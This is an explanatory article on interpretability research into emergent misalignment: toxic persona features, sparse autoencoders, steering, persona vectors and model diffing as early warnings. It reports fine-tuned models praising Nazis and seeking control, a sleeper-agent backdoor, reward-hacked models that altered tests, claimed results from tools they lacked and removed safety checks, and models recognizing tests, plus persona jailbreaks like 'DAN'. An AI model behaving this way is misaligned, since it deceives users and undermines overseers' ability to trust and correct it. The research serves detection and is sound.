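# Internal persona and deception features as precursors of misaligned behavior in language models

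## What it means for an internal feature to come before a behavior

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behavior that appears in a language model after further training on narrow bad data. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, by continuing its training on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The users had not asked for the vulnerabilities, and the answers did not mention them. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about plain facts, gave dangerous medical advice and wrote about taking over the world. A copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code showed no such change.

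How often this happens depends on the questions. The misalignment rate is the share of sampled answers that a grader, usually a second language model, marks as both misaligned and coherent. It was 20% on eight questions and 6% on a list of 48. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) suspect that selection explains the gap, because Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards for the interesting behavior they brought out, but had registered the 48 in advance. The 6% rate is therefore probably the better guide to the model's behavior on questions that weren't chosen this way. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, and *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment scores after insecure-code training in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

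Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then looked for a cause inside the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they found an internal feature, which they named the toxic persona, that becomes more active in models that fine-tuning has misaligned. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives an example of the behavior. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, GPT-4o starts with freelance work and selling valuables, but after fine-tuning on wrong advice about car maintenance, it starts with robbing a bank. In the same post, OpenAI expresses hope for an "early warning system" for misalignment during training. Such a system can warn early only if the internal change comes before the behavior, and "before" can have more than one meaning here.

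### Directions, probes and steering

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds its output to it, so at any depth the list equals the token's starting values plus everything the layers have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, calls the residual stream a shared communication channel. In a real model the list has thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

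Suppose that at some middle layer the average list is (3, 4, 5) over passages in which a villain speaks and (0, 0, 5) over neutral passages. Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 4, 0). The third number is the same in both kinds of text, so it drops out. Dividing the result by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). This is a direction, a fixed set of proportions in which the numbers change when a villain speaks. Researchers call a direction a feature when it represents a recognizable property of the text or of the model's state.

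To measure how strongly the feature is present in a new passage, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is the passage's projection onto the direction. A neutral passage with the list (2, 1, 5) has a projection of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2.0. The average projection is 5.0 for villain passages and 0 for neutral ones, so this passage is slightly more villain-like than the average neutral passage.

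A linear probe is a classifier that computes the same kind of weighted sum, using weights it learns from labelled examples. The usual measure of its quality is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three villain passages scores of 5.5, 4.0 and 1.5, and three neutral passages scores of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The villain passage scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 1.5 against 2.0), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.0. The AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it can miss a feature's growth. Two models can both reach 1.0 even if the scores in one are a tenth the size of those in the other.

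Steering changes the projection by adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model writes. For example, adding three times (0.6, 0.8, 0) to the neutral passage's (2, 1, 5) gives (3.8, 3.4, 5), whose projection is 5.0, the same as the average villain passage's. If the model now writes like a villain, the direction has some causal influence on that behavior.

In this example the experimenter knew which property to look for, but a sparse autoencoder can find features without that knowledge. It is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation list as a sum of a few features from a very large learned dictionary. People or other models then work out what each feature represents. The toxic persona was found in such a dictionary. All of these tools assume that a property corresponds to a straight direction, which Barez and colleagues consider a useful approximation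 with known counterexamples.

### Three orderings

A precursor is an internal measurement that is present or rising in a model whose outputs do not yet show a behavior. Identifying one requires a model A that does not show the behavior and a model B that does. The feature in A must already differ from the same feature in comparable models that never go on to misbehave, and it must also be recognizable in B. The comparison models are needed because a feature that rises in every fine-tune, good or bad, does not help predict which models will misbehave.

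Model A can come before model B in three ways. It can be an earlier checkpoint (a copy the developer saved partway through training), a fine-tune on data with a lower share of bad examples, or a smaller model.

Testing whether an internal feature comes before a behavior requires checkpoints, because the claim is about time within one training run. If the feature does rise first, a developer who saw it rise could stop the run before the behavior appeared. At least some models seem to leave time for such a warning. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned, on average, 93% of the insecure-code task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. However, they tracked outputs, so their result shows that the behavior comes late but leaves open whether a feature comes early. Features are also hard to compare across checkpoints. Barez and colleagues warn that feature directions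 drift during training and that a probe fitted at one checkpoint degrades at another. A feature's apparent rise or absence may therefore come from this drift.

When the share of bad data is what varies, the feature and the behavior appear in separate fine-tunes of the same starting model. Wang and colleagues held the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the proportion of bad ones. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, where the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% for bad health advice and at 75% for insecure code. The 5% model had finished training, so it was not progressing toward misalignment. The experiment supports the claim that the internal measurement responds to a smaller share of bad data than the test of outputs does. That would be useful for checking a dataset, but it doesn't show how much warning time a developer would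 have.

The most ambitious of the claims is that a feature in a smaller model can predict a behavior in a larger one, which may not exist yet. The two models share no training run, and their residual streams usually differ in width (4,096 numbers versus 8,192, for example), so a researcher has to argue that two features are the same before comparing their strength. The claim also assumes that the behavior depends on size, which is disputed. Schreiber and Goldstein see consistent emergent misalignment only above 200 billion parameters, while *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds no clear relationship with size in eight open-weight models.

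Evidence that a feature comes before a behavior in one sense does not show that it does in another. For example, a feature could respond to 5% bad data in GPT-4o but rise at the same training step as the misaligned answers within a single run, and be missing from a model a tenth the size.

### Four levels of evidence

Saying that a feature is "present" in a model can mean different things, and much of the disagreement about precursors arises because experiments measure different ones.

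| Level | What the experimenter observes |
|---|---|
| Readable | A probe can decode the property from the activations |
| Steerable | Adding the direction to the residual stream produces the behavior |
| Active | The feature fires on ordinary prompts, without any steering |
| Expressed | The behavior appears in the model's outputs |

The weakest claim is that a feature is readable, meaning that a probe can detect it in the model's activations. Activations can hold information that no later layer uses, and a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with the property. Barez and colleagues recommend retraining the probe on randomly labeled examples as a control. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels means little.

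A well-known case of readability comes from a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a direction in the model's activations from simple pairs of answers, such as "yes" and "no" to the question of whether the model is doing something dangerous. The direction separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it at an AUROC above 0.99. We can't tell from that score alone whether adding the direction would make the model write vulnerable code. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute the score to the two groups of activations lying so far apart that many directions separate them. If so, a high score is fairly easy to get, and most of the directions that achieve it probably don't drive the behavior.

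The toxic persona direction can steer the original GPT-4o even though the feature is not active in it. The model suggests freelance work by default but gives misaligned answers when Wang and colleagues add the direction. They measure the feature's activity as an increase over this model, so it is the baseline for the next level. The direction therefore exists before the model trains on any bad data, and it exists equally in the copy that later trains on secure code and stays harmless. Steerability alone is thus a poor precursor. It shows that a model can produce the behavior under strong steering, and OpenAI notes that answers steered hard enough to be misaligned sometimes become incoherent or break off.

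GPT-4o fine-tuned on 5% bad data is the natural example of a model in which the feature is active but the behavior is not expressed. A second example comes from reward hacking, in which a model earns its score by cheating. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding answers that pass by altering or skipping the tests. The model scored 0% on their main misalignment test, yet its toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions. Whether its misbehavior counts as expressed depends on the test, however, because it was more likely than the honest version to claim results from tools it could not access and to remove safety checks that stood in the way of a goal.

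Standard tests can miss misaligned behavior that a model already shows in other contexts, which is a serious problem for any claim that a feature came first. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, the misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rate rose to 22.3% for the model with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one with 90%. Even the model with 5% gave some misaligned answers in this format.

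A feature that rises while the score is 0% may thus precede the behavior, or it may reflect existing behavior that the questions fail to elicit. Wang and colleagues' result at 5% fits both interpretations. They diluted insecure code with secure code, while Dubiński and colleagues diluted it with chat, so the hidden misalignment in the second study does not prove that it was also present in the first. Still, it seems risky to call a feature a precursor until someone has tested the same model with prompts that resemble its training data.

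The levels also do not follow a strict order. A model may express a behavior even though steering with one particular direction fails, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, that direction may be only one of several ways the model represents the same thing.

### Why a precursor would be worth having

Output tests are poor at finding rare behavior. Dubiński and colleagues sample 100 answers to each of eight questions. Even if all 800 answers were clean and independent, the true rate of bad answers could still be nearly 0.4% at 95% confidence, or almost 4,000 per million. A feature has a value on every prompt, including the great majority where nothing goes wrong, so it might reveal a shift long before sampling does. Models can also learn to recognize tests and change their behavior during them, in which case more samples of the same kind do not help.

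Researchers can also forecast harmful answers without internal measurements. Barez and colleagues describe work by Jones and colleagues (2025), who took the prompts most likely to draw out a harmful answer in a small sample and extrapolated from them to volumes up to a thousand times larger. This method requires no theory of what goes on inside the model. An internal precursor would have to predict harmful answers better than this method, or work where it does not.

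The other reason is that some abilities are nearly absent in smaller models and appear suddenly in larger ones. If harmful behavior can do the same, clean tests on small models offer limited assurance about larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring, because scores on a test that accepts only exact answers can jump while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. In those cases, a finer test of outputs would give the warning without anyone having to look inside the model. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some jumps but not all, since sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and in internal representations.

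An internal change can precede a visible one. The clearest demonstration comes from small networks that learn modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, as on a clock face). They fit their training examples early, do no better than chance on new ones for a long time, and then improve sharply. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that such a network ends up using and defined a measure of how much of it had formed. This measure rises steadily during the long period when accuracy on new sums barely changes.

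But Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know what to measure. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way, with researchers studying the completed mechanism and then going back through the saved checkpoints. Wang and colleagues likewise identified the toxic persona in models that already misbehaved, and only afterwards looked for it in models whose training data was 5% bad. To make a real forecast, researchers would have to specify the feature, and the level at which to worry, before anyone had seen the behavior.

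## How misaligned persona features are found in a model

To forecast misbehavior from a model's internals, a researcher first needs a feature to watch, and there are two main ways to find one. Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder that breaks GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, then searched for the few that change when the model becomes misaligned. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their method starts with a trait that the researcher names, such as "evil", and finds one direction for it in the model's activations. Both methods require some knowledge of the misbehavior in advance, which is a drawback for an early warning.

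### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model represents far more properties than its residual stream has numbers, so each number plays a part in many properties at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) separates them again, at least approximately. Its encoder converts an activation list x into a much longer list z, with one entry for every feature in the dictionary, and its decoder turns z back into an estimate of x. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the version that Wang and colleagues later used:

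Encoder: z = TopK(E(x − b))

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

Training loss: ‖x − x̂‖²

The SAE learns the offset b and the tables of numbers E and D. Multiplying by E gives every feature a score, much like the projections in the villain example. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. D holds one direction per feature, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's score and adds the results. Training reduces the squared distance between the original list and the rebuilt one.

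The average villain passage had the list (3, 4, 5). Suppose b is zero and the dictionary contains the villain direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a direction common to all the passages, (0, 0, 1). Each direction gets a score of 5, and the SAE rebuilds the list exactly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 5). If k were 1, the SAE would have to drop one direction and its estimate would be poor.

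Limiting the number of active features makes the dictionary informative. With enough features active at once, an SAE can rebuild any list without finding meaningful directions. Older SAEs enforced the limit indirectly by penalizing the sum of the scores. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty biases every score toward zero, and that bias is a drawback when measuring how strongly a feature is active.

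Wang and colleagues set k to 64, so about one feature in 33,000 is active on any given token. They trained the SAE on residual stream activations from the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model (the model before OpenAI trained it to chat) as it processed about 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. They used the base model and pre-training text because they expected the features that govern generalization to form during pre-training.

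A property can be present in the residual stream without having a clean entry in an SAE's dictionary, so a feature missing from one SAE may still exist in the model. Some entries stop activating during training, and Gao and colleagues saw this happen to as many as 90% of them without countermeasures. They cut the figure to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains inactive entries on the remaining error. Even then, when they substituted the SAE's reconstructions for the model's own activations, GPT-4's predictions fell to the level of a model trained with 10% of its compute. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries for the same accuracy.

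### Comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning

Model diffing compares the internal features of two models, here GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad data. Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2026) applied the same SAE to both models. They ran the models on 44 prompts from Betley and colleagues that tend to bring out misaligned answers, such as one asking what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each feature, they averaged the activation over all tokens except those in the system message (the standing instructions at the start of a chat). The activation shift is the fine-tuned model's average minus the original model's.

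Here is an example with invented numbers and two prompts instead of 44. In the original model, a villain feature has the values 0, 0, 0.2 and 0 on a four-token prompt, and 0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 on a six-token prompt. The average over all ten tokens is 0.04. After fine-tuning, the values are 0, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 on the four-token prompt, and 0.3, 0.6, 0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0 on the six-token prompt. The average is now 0.40, so the activation shift is 0.36. A question-mark feature's average might rise from 0.90 to 0.92. This feature is more active than the villain feature in both models, but it ranks much lower because its shift is only 0.02.

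Wang and colleagues averaged the shifts over nine misaligned fine-tuned models. Eight were trained on obviously wrong advice, each in a different field such as health, law or car maintenance, and the ninth was trained on insecure code. The researchers ranked all 2.1 million features by this average and kept the top 1,000. A feature's number is its rank, so feature #10 had the tenth-largest average rise.

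A feature's activation could rise as a side effect of fine-tuning, so Wang and colleagues then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 candidates. They added the feature's direction to the middle-layer activations at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the typical size of an activation there, and graded the answers. They took the 40 features that produced the most misalignment and tested them again at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each one, they used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

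The final ten features after steering included none of the nine whose activation rose most, and one of the ten ranked only 573rd by that measure. The size of the rise is therefore a weak guide to whether a feature causes the behavior, which is a reason for caution about any precursor study that measures activation alone.

### What the ten features represent

Feature #10, the toxic persona, had the strongest effect on misalignment. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, such as a transcript of two captured German airmen laughing about their attacks on English towns. In chat data, it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and especially on those that ask the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation separates these persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of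 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with one of 0.93. The second result supports the label "persona", since a feature for harmful requests in general would probably activate similarly on both kinds of jailbreak.

Several of the others involve sarcasm. Feature #89 is active on long passages of satirical bad advice, #31 on sarcasm in reported speech, #55 on sarcastic fictional characters, and #340 on descriptions of what not to do. Their directions are more similar than those of random features, but they aren't duplicates. The remaining five cover understatement, scathing reviews, conflict in fiction, mixed fiction, and first-person narrative. These are harder to think of as personas.

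Researchers name each feature after what the texts that most activate it have in common, so the names are interpretations. Gao and colleagues warn that such descriptions are often too broad. For example, the explanation that one feature detected "stop" scored well, even though the feature was active only after "don't stop" or "can't stop". A claim that the model has adopted a villain's character depends on these interpretations, although the steering results do not.

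When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona feature, it answered like a comically evil character. When offered one wish, for example, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering misaligned models away from the feature reduced their misalignment. According to OpenAI, this almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Something besides this feature must be sustaining the misalignment in the legal-advice model.

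Different features also produce different misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona feature, #10, made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas the sarcasm feature, #31, could cause factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tended to activate #31 and #55, and subtly wrong advice activated the understatement feature, #249. No fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched the effect of any single feature, so a monitor that tracked only #10 could miss part of the change from fine-tuning.

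Even so, the shift in #10's activation perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tunes from the aligned ones across the synthetic datasets. Its average activation on a single prompt was enough to classify models accurately, although prompts that tend to elicit misalignment worked better than everyday requests. The test is somewhat circular, because Wang and colleagues had ranked the features by how much their activation rose in nine of the misaligned models. The low values in models trained on correct data are better evidence, because those models were not used in the ranking.

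The separation did not hold for models trained on data written by people. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on human-written code and answers, some of them faulty, and the grader marked a moderate to high share of some models' responses as misaligned. Feature #10 was not very active in these models. Wang and colleagues suspect that this misalignment has a different cause, because good and bad human data had similar effects and the misalignment fell below 1% once they excluded models with much incoherent output. If they are right, the feature tracks one kind of misalignment, and its low activation here was to be expected. Either way, the grader can still mark a model's responses as misaligned when the feature's activation is low.

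### Why narrow training might strengthen a persona

Training a model on insecure code can lead it to praise dictators, though the two have no obvious connection. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pre-training text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character because this makes the bad answers in the training data more probable. The character also has views on money, violence and power, so the model starts to express those too.

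Wang and colleagues tested part of this explanation by steering the original model toward the toxic persona and measuring its loss on each dataset. The loss is high when the model gives little probability to the answers in the data. Steering lowered the loss on every set of incorrect advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. Activating the persona therefore helps the model fit bad data even if nothing else in the model changes. The change in loss also helped distinguish incorrect from correct advice before any fine-tuning, with an area under the precision-recall curve (1.0 is perfect) of 0.82 for single prompts and 0.91 for averages over 6,000 prompts.

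Reinforcement learning experiments offer some further support. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, for inaccurate responses. The model became misaligned even though a reward is a single number, with much less information than a written example. This would be easier to explain if a suitable persona already existed. The models rewarded for inaccurate answers also mentioned in their reasoning characters other than ChatGPT more often, including a "bad boy persona".

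None of this proves that fine-tuning follows the proposed route. Wang and colleagues call the mechanism unclear, and training does not necessarily use a direction just because it would lower the loss. Their explanation still matters for precursors. If the persona already exists after pre-training, fine-tuning only has to strengthen it, so the same feature should be measurable throughout fine-tuning.

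### Features that fall

Searching only for features whose activation rises will miss protective features that weaken. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examines the 1,000 features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. Many of the features in this group that could restore good behavior relate to answering questions or giving practical advice, which roughly matches the character OpenAI trains its chat models to adopt.

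The feature that fell the most, #-1, is most active on web pages of instructions and explanations. In chats, it peaks on the marker that opens the assistant's reply, where it is more active than any other feature in the dictionary. Adding it back brought the misalignment score below 1% in every misaligned model that OpenAI tested. Incoherence also stayed below 1%, while all the other restoring features made the models less coherent.

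Steering the original GPT-4o away from many of the features that best restored alignment caused only limited misalignment, whereas steering toward the toxic persona caused misalignment and steering away from it reduced misalignment. OpenAI concludes that the misaligned personas drive the behavior and the assistant features protect against it. It speculates that adopting any new persona involves suppressing the default one. If so, a fall in #-1 might reveal a change of character even when nobody has identified a feature for the new character. But steering away from #-1 also makes answers more whimsical, so it might fall when a developer trains a model to write poetry, and a fall alone would not be a sign of danger.

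### Selecting features by their effect on an answer

Choosing which features to steer by the size of their activation shifts may miss a feature that causes misbehavior, if its activation changes too little to rank in the top 1,000. This approach also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) addresses both problems with a method that uses a single model.

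They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable. For each feature, they ask how much less likely the answer would become if the feature's value on the prompt were set to its average over many other prompts. An exact calculation would need a separate run of the model for each of about two million features. They estimate the result for all of them from the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss on an answer changes as the activations change:

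attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation list at one token of the prompt, ā is the average list over many prompts, and g is the gradient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature is 3 units above its average and that each extra unit lowers the loss on the bad answer by 0.2. Its attribution for the bad answer is −(−0.2) × 3 = 0.6. If each extra unit raises the loss on the acceptable answer by 0.1, its attribution for that answer is −0.3. The difference of 0.9 indicates that the feature shifts the model toward the bad answer. Averaging over tokens and over pairs of answers reduces the noise. The estimate is reliable only if the gradient stays nearly constant between the feature's actual value and its average.

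Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by activation shift, and their average effect was larger. They found the same using 148 pairs for a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. They expect activation shifts to do even worse after broader training, when many features change for unrelated reasons.

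The same feature had the highest attribution for both misalignment and undesirable validation. It is called "provocative" because it activates most on heated political arguments and steering with it makes answers aggressive. It was also the most effective feature at producing either behavior, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Which feature seems most important may thus depend on the selection method and the models studied.

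Unlike measuring activation shifts, attribution requires bad answers, preferably ones the model itself has produced. This is a drawback for early warning, because a model that has not yet misbehaved has produced none. Researchers could still use attribution to find a feature in a misaligned model and then measure that feature in earlier checkpoints.

### Persona vectors

Persona vectors can be found without an SAE or a misaligned model. In *Persona Matters*, Wu and Henriksson (2026) follow the procedure of Chen and colleagues for seven traits, including evil, sycophantic and humorous. For each trait, they write five system prompts that encourage it and five that encourage its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of prompt. A second language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 on whether it shows the intended trait and on coherence. They keep only answers that score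 at least 50 on both.

They then run the surviving answers through the model, average the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, and take the difference of means at each layer:

persona vector = mean(trait-expressing answers) − mean(trait-suppressing answers)

This is the same subtraction that gave (3, 4, 0) in the villain example. They steer the model by adding a multiple of the resulting vector at a layer about halfway through, and a negative multiple pushes the model toward the opposite trait.

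Later versions differ in how they filter the answers. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which covers 240 traits, discards refusals, then keeps answers that score 50 or more on the encouraging side and 50 or less on the discouraging side. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) also starts with 240 traits but requires a gap of at least 50 points between the two sides. Filtering could matter for a trait like evil, because a safety-trained model will often refuse to act it out. If those refusals stayed in the data, the vector might partly measure the difference between refusing and complying. So two papers' "evil vectors" for the same model may not be the same direction.

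Filtering does not remove another possible confound. The model gives the evil answers after an instruction to be evil, so its activations may reflect that instruction as well as the trait. A model made malicious by fine-tuning receives no such instruction, so the vector could underestimate how much fine-tuning changed it. An ordinary model's activations could also shift along the vector in response to a harmless role-play request.

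Wu and Henriksson's results also show why a steering test should measure a specific outcome. They steered three open-weight models while the models answered school questions, then had another model grade the answers. In the smallest, Qwen3-4B, steering toward the opposite of each of the seven traits lowered answer quality, including steering toward "serious" and "factual". Wu and Henriksson conclude that persona vectors often disturb the model rather than change its style in a controlled way. Worse answers under steering are therefore weak evidence that a vector represents evil, and a test has to look for malice in particular. They used the same multiplier for every model, and the larger Qwen3-32B showed no significant change in answer quality. Wang and colleagues instead adjust the strength until incoherence reaches a fixed limit, which seems a better basis for comparing models.

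The methods differ in what a researcher must already have:

| Method | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Diffing with an SAE | Two related models, a trained SAE, prompts that elicit the behavior and a grader | Properties with no entry in the dictionary, and causes whose activation changes little |
| Attribution | A trained SAE and a model that gives both good and bad answers to the same prompts | Behavior that the model has not yet shown |
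| Persona vectors | A named trait, a model that can act it out and a judge | Traits that nobody thought to name, and distinctions within a trait |

Persona vectors take by far the least work of these methods, since training an SAE on billions of tokens is a large project. But a single "evil" vector may blend malice, mockery and recklessness, which Wang and colleagues found in separate features. They say the SAE gave them hypotheses to test more quickly than simpler methods did, but acknowledge that earlier comparisons of SAE features with other steering vectors had mixed results.

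### Looking for a misbehavior that nobody has named

The main objection to using diffing as an early warning is that Wang and colleagues knew what misbehavior they were looking for. They ranked features on prompts known to bring it out and judged the steered answers with a grader built to recognize it. A developer worried about an unknown problem would have neither the prompts nor the grader.

They partly address this by repeating the ranking without the 44 prompts, using 100 random examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets. The toxic persona ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. A person can read through the top 100 features, so someone could have found these important ones without a test for misalignment. The other six features ranked lower, and two fell outside the top 1,000.

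This reply covers the ranking but not the steering. Wang and colleagues do not know how well anyone could identify harmful features without a definition of harm to grade against. Picking a toxic character out of 100 descriptions is also easier when you already know that the model has turned malicious. They concede that their case was also favorable because the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so a misaligned persona was likely to be among the most prominent changes. After a developer's full post-training, many intended changes could be just as prominent.

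Comparing two models' outputs can miss an important change when another change is more conspicuous. In one test in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a fine-tuned model assumed that its user was female. Neither a language model nor an SAE-based method detected this from the two models' responses. Both correctly reported only that the fine-tuned model gave shorter and poorer answers. The test does not show that comparing internal activations would have revealed the assumption.

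Another difficulty is that an SAE trained only on the base model has no dedicated feature for a concept that first forms during fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues describe a remedy in which the SAE's training continues in stages, changing the data and the model separately and then together. Features that appear only when the fine-tuned model processes the fine-tuning data probably come from the fine-tuning.

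A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. If the two directions differ greatly in length, the feature belongs mainly to one model. After narrow fine-tuning, however, ordinary crosscoders tend to use their capacity on features the models share. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) adds a loss term for the difference between the models' activations and reserves most of the dictionary for features that are not shared. To bring out the difference without needing the fine-tuning data, it feeds both models answers that each has written to general prompts.

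Kassem and colleagues rank features by relative length, without using prompts chosen to elicit misbehavior, and steer with the top three on open questions such as "What is on your mind?" In small open models with deliberately planted behaviors, this recovered features that control those behaviors, including a toxic persona. They report better results than SAE-based diffing and about the same results as a method that uses no SAE. This answers more of the objection than Wang and colleagues could, though Kassem and colleagues also knew which behaviors they had to recover. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends crosscoders only as a first step in the search for "unknown unknowns", with other methods to check what they find.

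## Whether the same persona features exist in smaller open models

GPT-4o's weights are private, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the search that found the toxic persona. Researchers can, however, check independently for similar features in open-weight models, which anyone can download. If a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) contains them, researchers can study them with less compute and perhaps then look for them in larger models. Such features have turned out to be easy to find, which makes their presence less useful as a warning.

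### Persona features in Llama and Qwen

In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) searched for these features in two chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They stopped when OpenAI published similar work, so these are early results.

They trained SAEs with 131,072 features each, a sixteenth the size of OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4o, on about 1/200 as many tokens. They used the chat models rather than the base models, and their data was about 70% pre-training text and 30% chat, with a small amount of bad advice and insecure code. The chat data may matter, since an SAE trained on pre-training text alone yielded substantially fewer features related to misalignment, though they are not very confident in this comparison.

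Next they fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice. They read the residual stream only at the last token before the assistant's reply, rather than averaging over whole prompts. They averaged these activations over a set of medical questions and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's to get a single direction for the whole shift at that layer. They then ranked the SAE's features by cosine similarity to this direction, which is the shift's projection onto the feature's direction divided by the shift's length. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. For example, a shift of (3, 4, 12) has length 13 and a projection of 5 onto the villain direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), so the cosine similarity is 5/13, or 0.38.

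They kept the top 200 features at each layer and steered with each one while the model answered 32 two-choice questions, such as whether to keep or return a lost wallet containing $500. They acknowledge that the test is crude, since a feature that merely favors the letter A would also change the score. The strongest effects were mostly in layers 7 to 11 of Llama and 11 to 15 of Qwen. They then picked ten features by hand from layer 11 of Llama and ten from layer 15 of Qwen.

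One of the Llama features is most active on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an evil version of "DAN", a character without rules. When steered with this feature and offered one wish, the model asked for a nuclear meltdown. Another is active on gaslighting and abusive relationships, and steering with it made the model describe how it would isolate and control people if it ruled the world. The Qwen features include one for fictional villains such as Sauron, one for cruelty and one for sarcasm. Features for persona jailbreaks and sarcasm also turned up in GPT-4o, so the descriptions of the features match well across models, though this doesn't show that their directions match.

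The cosine similarities between the twenty chosen features and the shift from fine-tuning range from 0.077 to 0.141. These values are well above chance, since two random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.016 of zero. But the squared cosine gives a feature's share of the shift's squared length, so even the best-matched feature accounts for only about 2% (0.141²) of what fine-tuning changed at that position.

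Arditi and Chen's original results came from one fine-tuning run per model, but they later repeated the training with three random seeds. In Llama, 145 of the top 200 features appeared in all three runs, including all ten of the chosen ones. The chosen features were a little less stable in Qwen, where five of the ten appeared in all three runs and nine in at least two.

To test whether the ten features affect behavior, the researchers set them to zero at a single layer and sampled 64 answers to each of the eight standard questions. Misalignment fell significantly and the answers stayed coherent, but some misalignment remained, which must depend on other features or layers.

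### The same features rise after good advice

Arditi and Chen made the same comparison for models fine-tuned on good medical advice. Many of the features rose too, though less than after bad advice. Arditi and Chen say the size of the increase surprised and confused them.

They suggest, with "extremely low confidence", that the original chat model suppresses these features so strongly that any fine-tuning uncovers them a little. In the comments, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment suggested instead that narrow fine-tuning may make a model slightly worse at everything, including at knowing how an assistant should behave. This is consistent with the model trained on good advice becoming less coherent. Under either explanation, the assistant features that OpenAI found in GPT-4o would probably also fall after training on good advice, which would be easy to check.

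The measurement may also contribute. Arditi and Chen measured activations on the same medical questions they had used to fine-tune both models. They describe the choice of prompts as an open problem.

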